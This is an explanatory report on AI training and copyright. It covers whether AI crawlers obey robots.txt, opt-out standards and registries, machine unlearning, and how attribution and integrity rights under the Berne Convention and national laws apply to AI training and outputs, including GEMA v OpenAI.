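The training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic passed both tests. Applebot's results conflict, possibly because other bots used its name. A crawler identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can copy, and Kim and colleagues attribute some apparent violations to such impostors. Both studies also provide little information about scrapers that disguise themselves as ordinary browsers. When the university site banned bots from all but one section, 90% of PerplexityBot's requests complied, but only 30.5% of GPTBot's did.

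A developer whose crawler is blocked from a site can also get the site's pages from Common Crawl's archive, which many developers train on. Common Crawl's bot, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, but many site owners don't block it. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that barred AI crawlers by name, the share that also barred CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

Crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question obey robots.txt less reliably. Liu and colleagues prompted 23 such crawlers, which outside companies ran through apps in ChatGPT's store, and 20 never opened the file. ChatGPT's built-in crawler obeyed it at the time, but according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI has since stated that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to fetches started by a user. Anthropic makes no such exception. These visits are for retrieval, not training, but a creator who thinks she has closed her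 site to AI may not expect them.

Firewalls are a stronger barrier than declarations of rights, and IPTC (2025) advises publishers to use both against AI crawlers. A firewall can refuse to send a page to any crawler it recognises. But some companies use one crawler for several purposes. Blocking Googlebot would remove a site from Google's search results, so an owner who only wants to refuse training has to rely on Google-Extended.

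### Late opt-outs and machine unlearning

A reservation affects only developers who check it before they use a work. Shoptet's new default could not remove copies that crawlers had made before the summer of 2026 or change models already trained on them. A late opt-out can keep a work out of the next model if the developer rechecks its stored data or collects fresh data.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a work's influence from a finished model. Retraining the model without the work is the certain way to do this, but it is very expensive for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost if they plan ahead. In a design called SISA, which EUIPO's *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025) covers in an annex, developers divide the training data into portions, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If a photographer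 objects, they retrain only the model that used her picture. SISA doesn't help with a large language model that a company has already trained as a single network on all its data.

Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights by training the model a little further and penalising it for producing the unwanted text. This can stop a chatbot from reproducing a song lyric on request, which would matter to a company in OpenAI's position after the Munich judgment. Proving that the lyric has gone is much harder, because a different prompt or more training may bring it back. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* showed that extra training can draw out long memorised passages. Too strong a correction also damages the model's other abilities.

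It is also unclear what the engineers should remove. If they delete the influence of a novel's text, the model still retains what it learned from reviews, quotations and fan fiction that describe the same characters. A company that has published its model's weights cannot change the copies that others have downloaded. Many developers settle for filtering close copies out of a model's output and leave the weights unchanged. A filter may block a near-copy of the photographer's storm picture, but it doesn't undo the picture's use in training.

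### Who may declare the opt-out

Article 4 of the copyright directive lets the rightholder opt out, but robots.txt is set by whoever controls the web server, who is often someone else. In the Kneschke case, the Hamburg appeal court attributed the picture agency's reservation to the photographer because the agency was his licensee under a contract. Lawenda notes that it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default reservation can be attributed to the rightholder in the same way. The answer could decide the status of most Czech and Slovak opt-outs.

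Several people may also hold rights in one work. A songwriter may have entrusted her rights to a collecting society and a publisher, while a record label owns the recording. If the society validly reserves the song, a developer cannot rely on the exception to copy the recording either, since every copy of the recording is also a copy of the song. The society needs a mandate that covers this right, and the songwriter may then be unable to permit training independently. An author who has transferred all her economic rights cannot make a reservation herself, though her contract may let her press the publisher to do so. Where an extended collective licence applies, a rightholder might have to opt out of it separately.

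### The case for keeping the opt-out

Supporters argue that the opt-out keeps most data accessible and spares developers from searching for millions of owners, while anyone who objects still has a veto. Biga (2026) makes the economic case in *The Battle for Data*, a brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Meta funded the research. Biga argues that if developers needed permission for every piece of content, so many owners could refuse that a valuable resource would go unused, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. He adds that AI companies have invested based on the current rules and could move elsewhere if the EU changed them.

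In Biga's central scenario, the opt-out preserves €942 billion of potential additional EU GDP by 2035, compared with an opt-in rule. That is 79% of the €1.2 trillion he expects from an exception without an opt-out. He treats the remaining €258 billion as the price of letting creators refuse.

The argument about searches is strong because so few online images carry any licence information. But it is a stronger argument against asking owners one at a time than against licensing in general, because a collective licence would also avoid most of the searching. The GDP figures are weaker evidence. They compare the opt-out with an opt-in regime that Biga assumes would substantially slow AI development, and they do not show how much creators would gain or lose. Meta's obvious interest in the result doesn't make the sums wrong, but it is a good reason to look for other estimates. Implement Consulting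 Group's *The TDM Equation*, which also puts a value on the EU's mining rules, acknowledges discussions with Google and CCIA Europe, a technology trade association.

Christian Peukert of the University of Lausanne studied the same choice for the European Parliament and was less favourable to unpaid use. According to PYMNTS, he concluded that exceptions without payment could weaken the incentive to create new work. But he also warned that developers could face high clearance costs and too little data under voluntary licensing alone, partly because of opt-outs.

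Low use of the opt-out supports the claim that it keeps data accessible, although counts of websites understate what developers lose when large publishers refuse. It is much weaker evidence that creators have a veto. Most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed wanted to refuse but did not know of the main tool for doing so. Biga himself says that reservations must be standardised and machine-readable for the system to work. The British government proposed a similar exception in December 2024 and later shelved it. Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that many respondents thought individuals could not realistically opt out across every platform and copy.

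### Standards and a registry

Site owners might use opt-outs more if they had one agreed way to express them. The European Commission's consultation evaluated seven protocols, and CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that rightholders disagree strongly. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard, set up a working group in January 2025 to define a shared vocabulary for AI preferences. The group was supposed to finish that August.

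The group stalled over what a creator should be able to refuse. Keller (2026), an editor of the draft, describes the dispute in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*. Publishers wanted to refuse AI summaries while staying in search results. AI developers that run search engines replied that search now depends so heavily on AI that they could not separate the two. The members also disagreed about a category covering all data mining, which some considered far too broad and others thought essential because nobody could predict future uses.

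The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) keeps only two categories, training and search. A site that refuses training but allows search would state "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements about a work conflict, the stricter one applies unless a contract provides otherwise. The draft does not require anyone to follow a preference, and it carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

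Companies have moved faster. Keller predicted in January 2026 that Cloudflare's Content Signals could become the standard in practice. By October, they accounted for 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones because of Shoptet. Private systems can also disappear. Spawning, a start-up that ran a "Do Not Train" registry for artists, apparently shut down in summer 2025, along with its registry.

A public registry could last longer and might solve the problem of the reposted photograph. A feasibility study for the Commission, published in July 2026, proposes identifying works by fingerprint, a code that software calculates from a file's content. The photographer would register her storm picture's fingerprint with a reservation. A developer that found the picture on the forum would calculate its fingerprint and check the registry for a match. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains that the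 method can recognise a work after compression, cropping or small edits, and that a rightholder could change her choice for every copy by updating one record.

An EU study recommends starting with a pilot in which a central search tool would connect registers run by industry or national bodies (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, is working on related copyright infrastructure, and the Commission will consider that work before deciding what to do. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports both an EU registry and a common standard. STM, an academic publishers' association, objects in its notice *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply.

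A registry would still depend on creators or their representatives to enter the works. Agencies and collecting societies could register works in bulk for many people who would never do it themselves, but according to the study, the registry would not decide who owns a work. If somebody else registered the photographer's picture, she would therefore have to settle the dispute elsewhere.

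## What do attribution and integrity rights let an author forbid?

The EU opt-out belongs to the rightholder, who may be a publisher, but moral rights stay with the author. French judges developed these rights in the nineteenth century, as Demetriades (2026) explains in *Verifying Human Works*, a Lund University thesis.

### Article 6bis of the Berne Convention

The Berne Convention has protected moral rights since its 1928 revision in Rome. Under Article 6bis of the current text, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, moral rights are independent of economic rights, and an author keeps them even after transferring the economic rights. The illustrator who sold the economic rights in her picture book therefore still has moral rights in its drawings.

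The attribution right is the right "to claim authorship of the work". Demetriades lists three ways to violate it: leaving the author's name off copies, putting someone else's name on them, and printing the author's name where readers will hardly notice it. It is less clear whether Article 6bis lets an author object when someone puts her name on a work she did not make. British and American law both give authors a separate right against this.

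The integrity right lets the author object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of the work. The original wording, which the *Year book of motion pictures* (1930) reprinted, covered only changes to the work itself. In 1948 the members added other actions "in relation to" the work, and the current text refers to "other derogatory action". An author can therefore argue that the article covers placing an unaltered drawing in a degrading setting, such as a racist pamphlet.

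The treatment must also be "prejudicial to his honor or reputation", so the author's dislike of it is not enough. The convention does not define either term or specify whether the author's own opinion counts.

After the author's death, attribution and integrity rights must last at least as long as the economic rights. However, a country whose law did not protect all of these moral rights after death when it joined may let some lapse. Each country chooses its own remedies.

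Article 6bis does not mention waiver. At the 1948 conference the French delegation wanted to make moral rights inalienable, according to an official report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The final text provides only that the rights survive a sale of the copyright. National laws on waiver now differ widely.

### Four national versions

| Country | How long the rights last | Can the author waive them? |
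|---|---|---|
| France | Forever | Not in general terms in advance |
| Germany | Until 70 years after the author's death | Only in part |
| United Kingdom | As long as copyright, usually 70 years after death | Yes, even for future works |
| United States (some visual art) | For the author's life, if made since mid-1991 | Yes, for named works and uses |

France gives authors the strongest rights. Its Intellectual Property Code protects an author's "right to respect for his name, his capacity and his work", in French Business Law's translation, and this right passes to the author's heirs. Authors also have a disclosure right, so they alone decide whether and how to release a work. In the classic case, the painter Charles Camoin slashed some canvases and threw them away, but somebody restored them and they later came up for sale. In 1931 a Paris court held that Camoin could still stop their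 release. The disclosure right ends once the author has released the work, according to *Le droit moral de l’auteur d’une œuvre*, a French guide. The illustrator could therefore use it to withhold the sketches in her drawer, but not the drawings already on her website.

French authors can withdraw a work after selling the rights, but they must first compensate the buyer for any loss, according to French Business Law's translation of *Article L121-4*. An author who later decides to publish the work must offer it to the same buyer first, on the original terms.

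German law treats economic and moral rights as parts of a single right that an author can leave to her heirs but cannot sell. She can instead license uses of the work, even very broadly. She controls first publication, can demand credit and can prohibit distortions that endanger her legitimate interests in the work. She can also revoke a licence if the work no longer reflects her convictions, but must compensate the licensee.

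In Britain, the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* requires an author to assert her attribution right before anyone can infringe it. If she does so in the contract that transfers the copyright, the assertion binds the buyer and all later owners, whether or not they know of it. A separate signed statement binds only people who have been told about it. This requirement seems to conflict with the Berne Convention, which forbids making authors' rights depend on formalities. Defenders of the requirement answer that Article 6bis grants only a right to "claim" authorship, and that an author claims authorship by asserting the right.

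An author does not have to assert the integrity right, as CopyrightUser's *The Mutilated Work* points out. But the right covers only additions, deletions, alterations and adaptations, so it would probably not help against the racist pamphlet. Neither right applies to work made for a newspaper or magazine and published there, which excludes much of what illustrators and journalists do.

The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989. Congress at first considered existing laws enough to protect moral rights, but in 1990 it passed the Visual Artists Rights Act. The act covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some photographs that exist in a single copy or a signed and numbered edition of up to 200. *Moral Rights in U.S. Copyright Law* lists posters, films and electronic publications among the exclusions. The illustrator's original ink drawing would qualify, but the image file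 on her website almost certainly would not. Artists can prevent harmful changes to works that qualify, and can prevent the destruction of those of "recognized stature".

In *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, Bambauer and Woods (2024) report a consensus that this act does not meet America's obligations under the convention. They describe a long history of resistance to moral rights. In 1988 Congress required distributors to label altered versions of certain classic films, including colourised ones, but it repealed the rule in 1992.

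American authors have also tried to use trademark law to get credit, but the Supreme Court largely blocked this in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had copied and edited a television series about the Second World War whose copyright had expired, and sold it on video as its own, without mentioning the original. Fox argued that this misled buyers about the "origin" of the goods. The Court held that the origin of a video is the company that produces the tapes, not the author of their content. Justice Scalia wrote that trademark law does not require a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". Otherwise, he said, someone selling a video of the film *Carmen Jones* might have to credit the studio, the writer of the musical, the composer of the opera and the author of the original story.

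### Three disputes over integrity

John Huston shot *The Asphalt Jungle* in black and white in 1950. His contract gave the studio all the copyrights and denied him any claim to authorship or moral rights, according to Quimbee's *Huston v. Société Turner Entertainment*. Turner Entertainment later acquired the film and colourised it, and the French channel La Cinq planned to broadcast the new version in June 1988. Huston had compared colourisation to pouring "40 tablespoons of sugar water over a roast". He had died in 1987, but his children and co-writer, Ben Maddow, went to court in Paris.

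La Cinq offered to show the original on the same evening and to host a debate, but a judge issued an interim order stopping the broadcast. He found that it would do "unmendable and intolerable damage", as The Christian Science Monitor's *The uncolorized truth* translates it. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, he considered it too difficult to decide at that stage whether colourisation violated the original work.

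The case then depended on who the author was. American law treated the studio that had hired Huston as the author, and in 1989 a French appeal court applied that rule. In May 1991 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the decision. It held that the people who created a work have moral rights in France, wherever the work comes from. Another appeal court later found that the colourised broadcast had violated those rights. Caslon's *Moral Rights Cases* puts the damages at 600,000 francs.

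*Snow v. Eaton Centre* (1982) concerned a sculpture of 60 flying geese that Michael Snow had made for a Toronto shopping centre. The centre tied red ribbons around the geese's necks for Christmas. Snow objected that the ribbons made his naturalistic work look ridiculous, and compared them to earrings on the Venus de Milo. The Ontario court agreed that they harmed his honour or reputation and ordered the centre to remove them, even though the centre owned the sculpture and nobody had damaged it.

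In *Amar Nath Sehgal v. Union of India* (2005), the Delhi High Court held that destroying a work is an extreme form of mutilation, because it reduces the body of work on which an artist's reputation rests. Sehgal had spent about five years on a huge bronze mural for a government conference centre in Delhi. In 1979 the government pulled it down without telling him and put the pieces in storage, where some broke and others disappeared. The government argued that it could do as it liked with the mural because it owned both the work and the copyright. The court ordered it to return the remains to Sehgal and pay him 500,000 rupees.

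### Who decides whether a change is harmful

The Canadian judge gave considerable weight to Snow's opinion. He held that harm to honour or reputation involves the author's subjective judgement, as long as it is reasonable, and noted that other respected artists agreed with Snow.

British judges have been more cautious. The cartoonist Bill Tidy drew dinosaurs for the Natural History Museum in London, which later printed them in a book at a fraction of their original size. Tidy complained that readers would think he could not be bothered to draw properly for the book. In 1995 a judge refused to rule in his favour without a trial because he wanted evidence of how the public saw the drawings. An illustrator who finds a reduced or cropped version of her work online would face the same difficulty in Britain.

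Even in France, where moral rights are perpetual, heirs cannot use them to forbid every sequel. More than a century after Victor Hugo's death in 1885, a descendant sued over two novels that continued *Les Misérables*, and the Paris appeal court held that no one could write a sequel to such a work without violating Hugo's moral right. The Cour de cassation (2007) overturned that judgment because the appeal court had not examined the new novels or found that they altered Hugo's work or confused readers about who had written them, and had disregarded the freedom to create. Whoever asserts the right must therefore show how the particular book violates it.

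### A veto without a price

Moral rights let an author forbid certain treatments of a work, but they do not give her general control over copying. Suppose a company prints an illustrator's drawing on 10,000 calendars without permission, unaltered and with her name visible. The company has infringed the economic right to copy, but probably not her moral rights. If she had sold that economic right, only the buyer could object to the copying.

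Moral rights also don't set a price for using a work. The courts in the Huston and Sehgal cases awarded money for harm already done, and Snow got the ribbons removed. None of the courts worked out a fair fee for the treatment. The Berne Convention's broadcasting rules treat payment and moral rights separately. Under Article 11bis, a country may replace an author's right to refuse a broadcast with a compulsory licence, but the author must receive equitable remuneration and the licence may not prejudice her moral rights. A broadcaster could therefore have a legal right to play a song and still have to credit the songwriter.

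Authors who still own their economic rights can sometimes use them to protect a work's integrity without relying on moral rights. Bambauer and Woods give the example of a Texas church that performed the musical *Hamilton* in 2022 without a licence and added Christian themes and anti-LGBTQ comments. The musical's author, Lin-Manuel Miranda, used his economic right to control adaptations to obtain damages, a written apology and an end to the performances. Moral rights matter most when an author has sold that economic right and cannot do the same.

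### Why waiver matters

If authors can waive moral rights, companies can make the waiver a condition of doing business. Huston's contract is an example. Caslon notes that Huston had given up his rights in the United States, but that French law treated them as inalienable, so the waiver had no effect in France.

Under British law, an author can waive her moral rights in all her works, including those she has not yet made, just by signing a document. If she waives them in favour of the copyright owner, the law presumes that the waiver also benefits the owner's licensees and successors. The illustrator could sign such a clause with her publisher and, years later, find that it protects a company she has never heard of. Canada also allows waivers, but under a rule reproduced in ROBIC (2017), selling the copyright does not by itself waive the moral rights.

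American law is stricter on this point, although its moral rights are much narrower. Under 17 U.S.C. §106A, a waiver must identify the work and the uses it covers, and it applies only to those. The rule is weaker for joint works, because one artist can waive the rights of all the others, whereas in Britain each joint author can waive only her own. Congress was concerned enough about waivers to order a study, which the U.S. Copyright Office published as *Waiver of Moral Rights in Visual Artworks* (1996).

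French authors can approve a specific change to their work, but they cannot give someone else a general right in advance to decide on changes. The Cour de cassation confirmed this in 2003 in a case about the pop song "On va s'aimer", which a restaurant chain had turned into an advertising jingle. The court held that the songwriters' contract could not let the music company decide on any adaptation it liked.

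There are reasonable arguments for allowing waivers, but they support consent to a known use much better than a waiver of everything in advance. A film producer needs to know that none of the many contributors will block the release, and a ghostwriter is paid partly to stay anonymous. A ban on waivers also prevents an author from selling something she may not value. However, a person who signs away her objections to all future changes cannot know what she is accepting. A consent norm based on moral rights would therefore need limits on waiver like those in French or American law, because otherwise it would mostly just add a waiver paragraph to standard contracts.

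### No common EU rule

EU law has harmonised most economic rights but leaves moral rights to the member states. All member states belong to the Berne Convention, so every EU author has some protection, but its extent varies. Swedish law, for example, requires credit "to the extent and in the manner required by proper usage", which depends on the customs of each field. An illustrator could be entitled to credit in France but not in Sweden for the same use.

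Demetriades traces why the European Commission has not harmonised moral rights. In 1988 the Commission considered that differences between national laws did not affect trade between member states. By 1995 it thought the question had become more urgent because digital technology was making works easier to modify, but in 2004 a staff paper again found no evidence of an effect on the internal market. Demetriades disagrees, because works now circulate online across all the member states and authors cannot be sure which rules apply. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property does not require members to protect moral rights either. It incorporates most of the Berne Convention but excludes Article 6bis, at the insistence of American negotiators.

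Some EU rules protect interests similar to those behind moral rights without using that term. In a 2014 case about a parody of a Belgian comic book, the Court of Justice held that authors have a legitimate interest in keeping their work from being associated with a discriminatory message. The CDSM Directive requires schools that rely on its exception for digital teaching to name the author where possible. Its general text and data mining exception has no such requirement. The Commission's May 2026 call for evidence on how the directive should change in response to generative AI did not mention moral rights.

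## Can moral rights be used against AI training?

The EU's text and data mining exception limits only economic rights, not moral rights. A developer that respects every opt-out may therefore still violate the moral rights of authors whose works are in its training set, if national law gives them a claim. Courts have barely tested this argument.

*The (forgotten) moral rights in the age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by the legal scholar Rita Matulionyte, raised this question early with a hypothetical case. Someone posts a photograph she took of a friend on Facebook, and a developer scrapes it to build Clearview AI, a face-recognition system. Police use the system to monitor an illegal COVID-related protest and arrest the friend. The photographer strongly opposes public surveillance, and nobody credited her for the picture.

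Under Australian law, Matulionyte finds that the missing credit could quite easily engage the attribution right, and that the surveillance use might engage the integrity right. But she expects Australia's broad defence of "reasonable use" to defeat such claims. Many other countries have no comparable defence, and she leaves open what courts in France or Germany would decide.

### Credit at the training stage

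In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes distinguishes non-attribution from misattribution. Non-attribution occurs when an illustrator's drawings help to train an image model and nobody credits her, while misattribution means that an output carries the wrong name. In 2023 the New York artist Tomer Hanuka discovered 400 images on sale under his name that someone had generated in his style.

The only moral rights claim that training by itself raises is non-attribution. The argument for a violation is that developers copy whole works, some delete authors' names while cleaning the files, and leaving the name off copies is a standard way to violate the attribution right. Developers can reply that the right protects an author's standing with an audience, and training copies have no audience. British law supports this reply, because it requires a credit only when somebody publishes the work commercially,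 exhibits it or otherwise presents it to the public. A Swedish author would have to show that crediting works used in training is customary, which it is not.

But Article 6bis of the Berne Convention contains no such condition, and some training copies do reach the public. Anyone could download The Pile, whose developers had removed copyright information from medical abstracts. An author probably has a better claim against someone who publishes a dataset without her name than against a company that keeps its copies on its own servers.

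There is also the practical objection that no image generator could display the names of everyone whose pictures it was trained on, and a list of millions would be unlikely to bring the illustrator any clients. But a developer could keep names attached to files and let authors search for their own names, which would tell them far more than the summary of large web domains that the EU requires. Identifying which works influenced a single output is a separate technical problem.

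Geddes suggests that Congress could create an attribution right specific to AI, under which the metadata of outputs would disclose the copyrighted works in the training data. She argues that this would direct buyers to the artists who originated a popular style, while leaving everyone free to work in that style.

Geddes prefers this to the "market dilution" theory that an American judge, Vince Chhabria, set out in June 2025. Under that theory, training can harm authors if a model floods the market with works similar enough to compete with theirs, even if none of those works copies protected expression. Geddes fears that the theory would also restrict people who work in a familiar genre. Her proposal depends on buyers caring who originated a style, but someone who only wants a cheap picture may never look at the metadata.

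### Names on outputs

The existing attribution right works best when a model reproduces a recognisable work. If an image generator returns a close copy of the illustrator's drawing without her name, she can complain as she would about an uncredited print. If the output only resembles her style, it contains no work of hers to claim. AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers, collected 39 reports on AI and copyright, mostly from its national groups. Henry (2025), in *Summary Report on "Copyright and AI" (SQ 295)*, found a consensus among the reports that an output in the same style as a training work should not infringe copyright.

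The position changes if somebody puts the illustrator's name on the imitation, because British and Australian law let authors object to false attribution. Hanuka's complaint would fit this right. A duty to credit could make the problem worse if developers carried it out carelessly. Some buyers might understand from a label with the illustrator's name that a model had learned from her, but others might think she drew or approved the picture.

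Companies can sometimes rely on trade marks instead. IBA's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the High Court in London found Stability AI liable for limited trade mark infringement because some versions of its image generator produced pictures with watermarks. Getty, which brought the case, is a large company with registered marks, but few illustrators have registered their signatures.

### Tokens and the integrity right

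Preparing a work for training changes it, sometimes drastically. In a case against the song-generation company Suno, Munich Regional Court I (2026) described how software cuts recordings into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and converts each into a token that encodes features such as volume and timbre. The process is designed to discard detail, and a songwriter could reasonably call it literal mutilation.

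An obvious objection to using moral rights against training is that nobody listens to the tokens into which a work is converted. Andrijevic, Catzeflis and colleagues explain in *Report of the Swiss Group* that Swiss legal scholars do not regard a purely technical transformation, such as recording a work in another medium, as a modification, because the work keeps its individual character. Similarly, MP3 files discard part of a recording, but songwriters do not usually consider this an attack on their honour. The Swiss lawyers do not rule out a claim where training involves heavier changes or creates a translation, but they consider moral rights claims more plausible at the output stage.

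An author might reply that the integrity right does not always depend on an audience. The Delhi High Court protected Amar Nath Sehgal's mural against destruction, even though a destroyed mural has no viewers. But the destruction reduced the body of work on which his reputation rested, while training leaves the original intact. The author could instead rely on honour, since the court in Michael Snow's case gave weight to his own reasonable view of the ribbons on his geese. Matulionyte thinks a broad reading of honour could help the photographer in her example. Her argument concerns the surveillance, though, and would be much weaker if the photographer objected only that software had turned the photograph into numbers.

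For AIPPI's 2025 comparative study, Nack, Henry and colleagues (*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) asked each national group whether authors could use moral rights to object to training. The Swiss group answered no in its report, and also opposed giving authors such a right in future. Henry's digest of the reports covers permission, exceptions, payment and sanctions, but not moral rights. AIPPI adopted a resolution on AI and copyright in Yokohama later that year.

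Integrity claims can be stronger against outputs because people read, see or hear them. A chatbot that returns a song lyric with wrong or missing lines has changed the work, and readers can notice the change and may blame the songwriter.

### The altered lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA made this argument in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had returned altered versions of the nine lyrics, and GEMA asked the court to stop OpenAI from presenting those versions as the lyricists' work. Its main claims concerned economic rights, and it won most of those. LG München I's full judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), shows that GEMA also relied on three rights that protect the lyricists personally.

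| Right | GEMA's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity right (section 14 of the Copyright Act) | OpenAI's settings mixed the lyrics with foreign text and so distorted them | Left undecided |
| General personality right (from the German constitution) | Naming the lyricists as authors of words they never wrote is a false statement about them | Rejected |
| Attribution right (section 13 of the Copyright Act), as a fallback | The lyricists can object to having their names on the altered versions | Rejected as unnecessary |

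GEMA blamed the alterations on the randomness that OpenAI builds into how ChatGPT chooses words. It argued that OpenAI had knowingly accepted the errors, that users could spread them by sharing links to their chats, and that people who treat ChatGPT as a reference work would attribute the altered words to the songwriters.

The court began with two songs, "36 Grad" and "Junge", which ChatGPT had credited to the bands that perform them, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, instead of to the lyricists. Replacing an author's name with someone else's is a classic complaint under the attribution right, but these songs fell outside the order GEMA had requested, which was only against naming the lyricists.

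For the other seven songs, the judges held that the personality right protects people against having somebody else's work attributed to them, citing a 1989 case about forged Emil Nolde pictures. GEMA's success on copyright undermined its personality claim. The court had already classified ChatGPT's altered lyrics as adaptations close enough to the lyricists' own songs to infringe, so they were not somebody else's work.

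The judges also saw no need to extend the personality right to this situation. A credit on a lyric affects a songwriter's professional life, which German law calls the social sphere. The law protects people in that sphere only against serious effects such as stigmatisation or social exclusion, and the court considered that the altered lyrics had no such effects.

GEMA's attribution claim failed because GEMA had already obtained an order against the outputs. If OpenAI may not use the altered lyrics at all, a further order about the names on them adds nothing. The court left the integrity claim undecided for a similar reason. But it noted that a claim about the name alone becomes relevant when an author has to tolerate an altered version, for example because she has licensed it. A lyricist whose publisher had sold AI rights might therefore win an attribution claim.

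Published summaries of this part of the case differ. The court never decided the integrity claim, although Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* states that it dismissed claims based on moral rights. The complaint concerned outputs, not training data as JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* describes. That article also reports that the complaint failed because no incorrect attribution had occurred, but the judgment gives a reason of that kind for only two of the nine songs. Taylor Wessing (2025) correctly identifies the rejected claim as one based on general personality rights. *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (Hitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in December 2025, so the judgment is not final.

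Two rulings from July 2026 add little guidance. On 31 July, Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno. The orders prohibit Suno from copying the songs for training, keeping them in its model or performing them publicly through its service without GEMA's consent. They also cover altered versions. The songwriters thus gained protection against unwanted changes through their economic rights, much as Lin-Manuel Miranda did with *Hamilton*.

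A week earlier, the Delhi High Court had refused an interim order against OpenAI in a case brought by the Indian news agency ANI. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that the court provisionally treated the storage of ANI's articles during training as fair dealing, an exception to the economic right to copy. ANI also complains that ChatGPT gives false information, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. The main case continues, but the court based its interim ruling on copying, market harm and the public interest.

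### Refusing a purpose

An author may care less about how software processes her work than about what people do with the model. An illustrator might accept the use of her drawings to train a general image generator but object strongly if a political group used them to train a model that makes racist cartoons.

The EU's Court of Justice recognised a related interest in its 2014 *Deckmyn* judgment (C-201/13). In 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a member of the Flemish far-right party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars with a reworked *Suske en Wiske* comic cover on the front. The original cover showed a benefactor scattering coins and people picking them up. The calendar showed the mayor of Ghent as the benefactor, and people of colour and people wearing veils picking up the coins. The comic artist's heirs and other rightholders sued, and Deckmyn argued that the drawing was a parody.

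The Court held that national judges must balance the parodist's freedom of expression against the rightholders' interests, including their interest in not having the comic associated with a discriminatory message. The dispute concerned an exception to economic rights, so the Court did not create a European moral right. Its reasoning could still help an author who argues that a racist use unreasonably prejudices her legitimate interests under the three-step test.

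A developer would answer that readers recognised the comic on Deckmyn's calendar, whereas nobody can see one drawing among billions in a training set. A general-purpose model also has no single purpose, and an author who could withdraw her work whenever any user did something hateful could in effect veto the whole model. These objections are strong in the case of a general chatbot but much weaker if a group deliberately trains a small model on one illustrator's work and publishes the results, since viewers may recognise her characters. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen, whose essay Geddes cites, has described how the far right altered her comics even before image generators made imitation easy.

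Geiger (2025), in *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, draws on human rights law to argue that the law should allow AI training and require payment to authors for commercial uses, while letting them object on moral grounds in limited cases. His examples include offensive and discriminatory uses, and harm to the integrity of information. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects authors' "moral and material interests", but it also gives everyone a right to take part in culture and share in scientific progress.

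The difficulty is deciding who judges the purpose. The writer of a racist pamphlet might claim that using it to train software that detects hate speech is derogatory. Authors might also try to block research that criticises them. A workable veto would need a test that judges can apply, such as whether the use associates the work with discrimination, and the author's dislike of the use could not be enough. Matulionyte's surveillance example would be harder to decide, because many reasonable people support police use of face recognition and many others find it abhorrent.

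### Unpublished drafts and withdrawal

The French disclosure right could matter for material the illustrator never released. Suppose she stores sketches online, and the storage company trains a model on them. The company could argue that training discloses nothing, because no person sees the sketches. That defence fails if the model has memorised a sketch and shows it to a user. The company would then have released a work its author had held back, as the sale of Charles Camoin's discarded canvases would have done.

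The right to withdraw a published work is less useful, because an author can only exercise it against someone who has acquired rights from her. A developer that relies on the text and data mining exception has no contract with the illustrator, so she has nothing to withdraw. If she did license her drawings, French law would in principle let her change her mind after compensating the developer for its loss.

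That compensation could be ruinous. OpenAI told the Munich court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn a particular work, and that training a new model takes six months. An illustrator could not pay for that retraining. She might more realistically withdraw her drawings from future training, since the developer would lose only the use of those drawings and could keep its existing model. A licence could let her do that without relying on the moral right.

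### American substitutes

American moral rights cover so few works that authors have turned to other laws. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, if they know or have reason to know that this will assist or conceal infringement. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI under this rule for removing author and copyright information from articles in its training data. Nack and colleagues report that a New York court dismissed the case in November 2024 because the sites had not sufficiently alleged that the removal harmed them.

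Under an attribution right, omitting the creator's name would itself be the injury. The American rule also requires a link to infringement, so it may offer little protection if a court decides that training is fair use.

Trademark law helps authors more against misattribution than against non-attribution. After *Dastar*, an author can rarely use it against a company that leaves out her name. But when somebody sells an image under Hanuka's name, buyers may believe that he made or approved it, and trademark law exists mainly to prevent such confusion. Most American states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or likeness.

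Some members of Congress want to go further. The NO FAKES Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2023, would protect people's voices and likenesses against digital replicas. Bambauer and Woods see such bills as attempts to introduce moral rights, and predicted that they would fail because American lawmakers and judges have long resisted those rights. In 2005, for instance, Congress passed the Family Movie Act, which lets households use technology that skips objectionable scenes in films. Directors were furious. They were already suing a company that provided edited copies of their films, and they later won the case.

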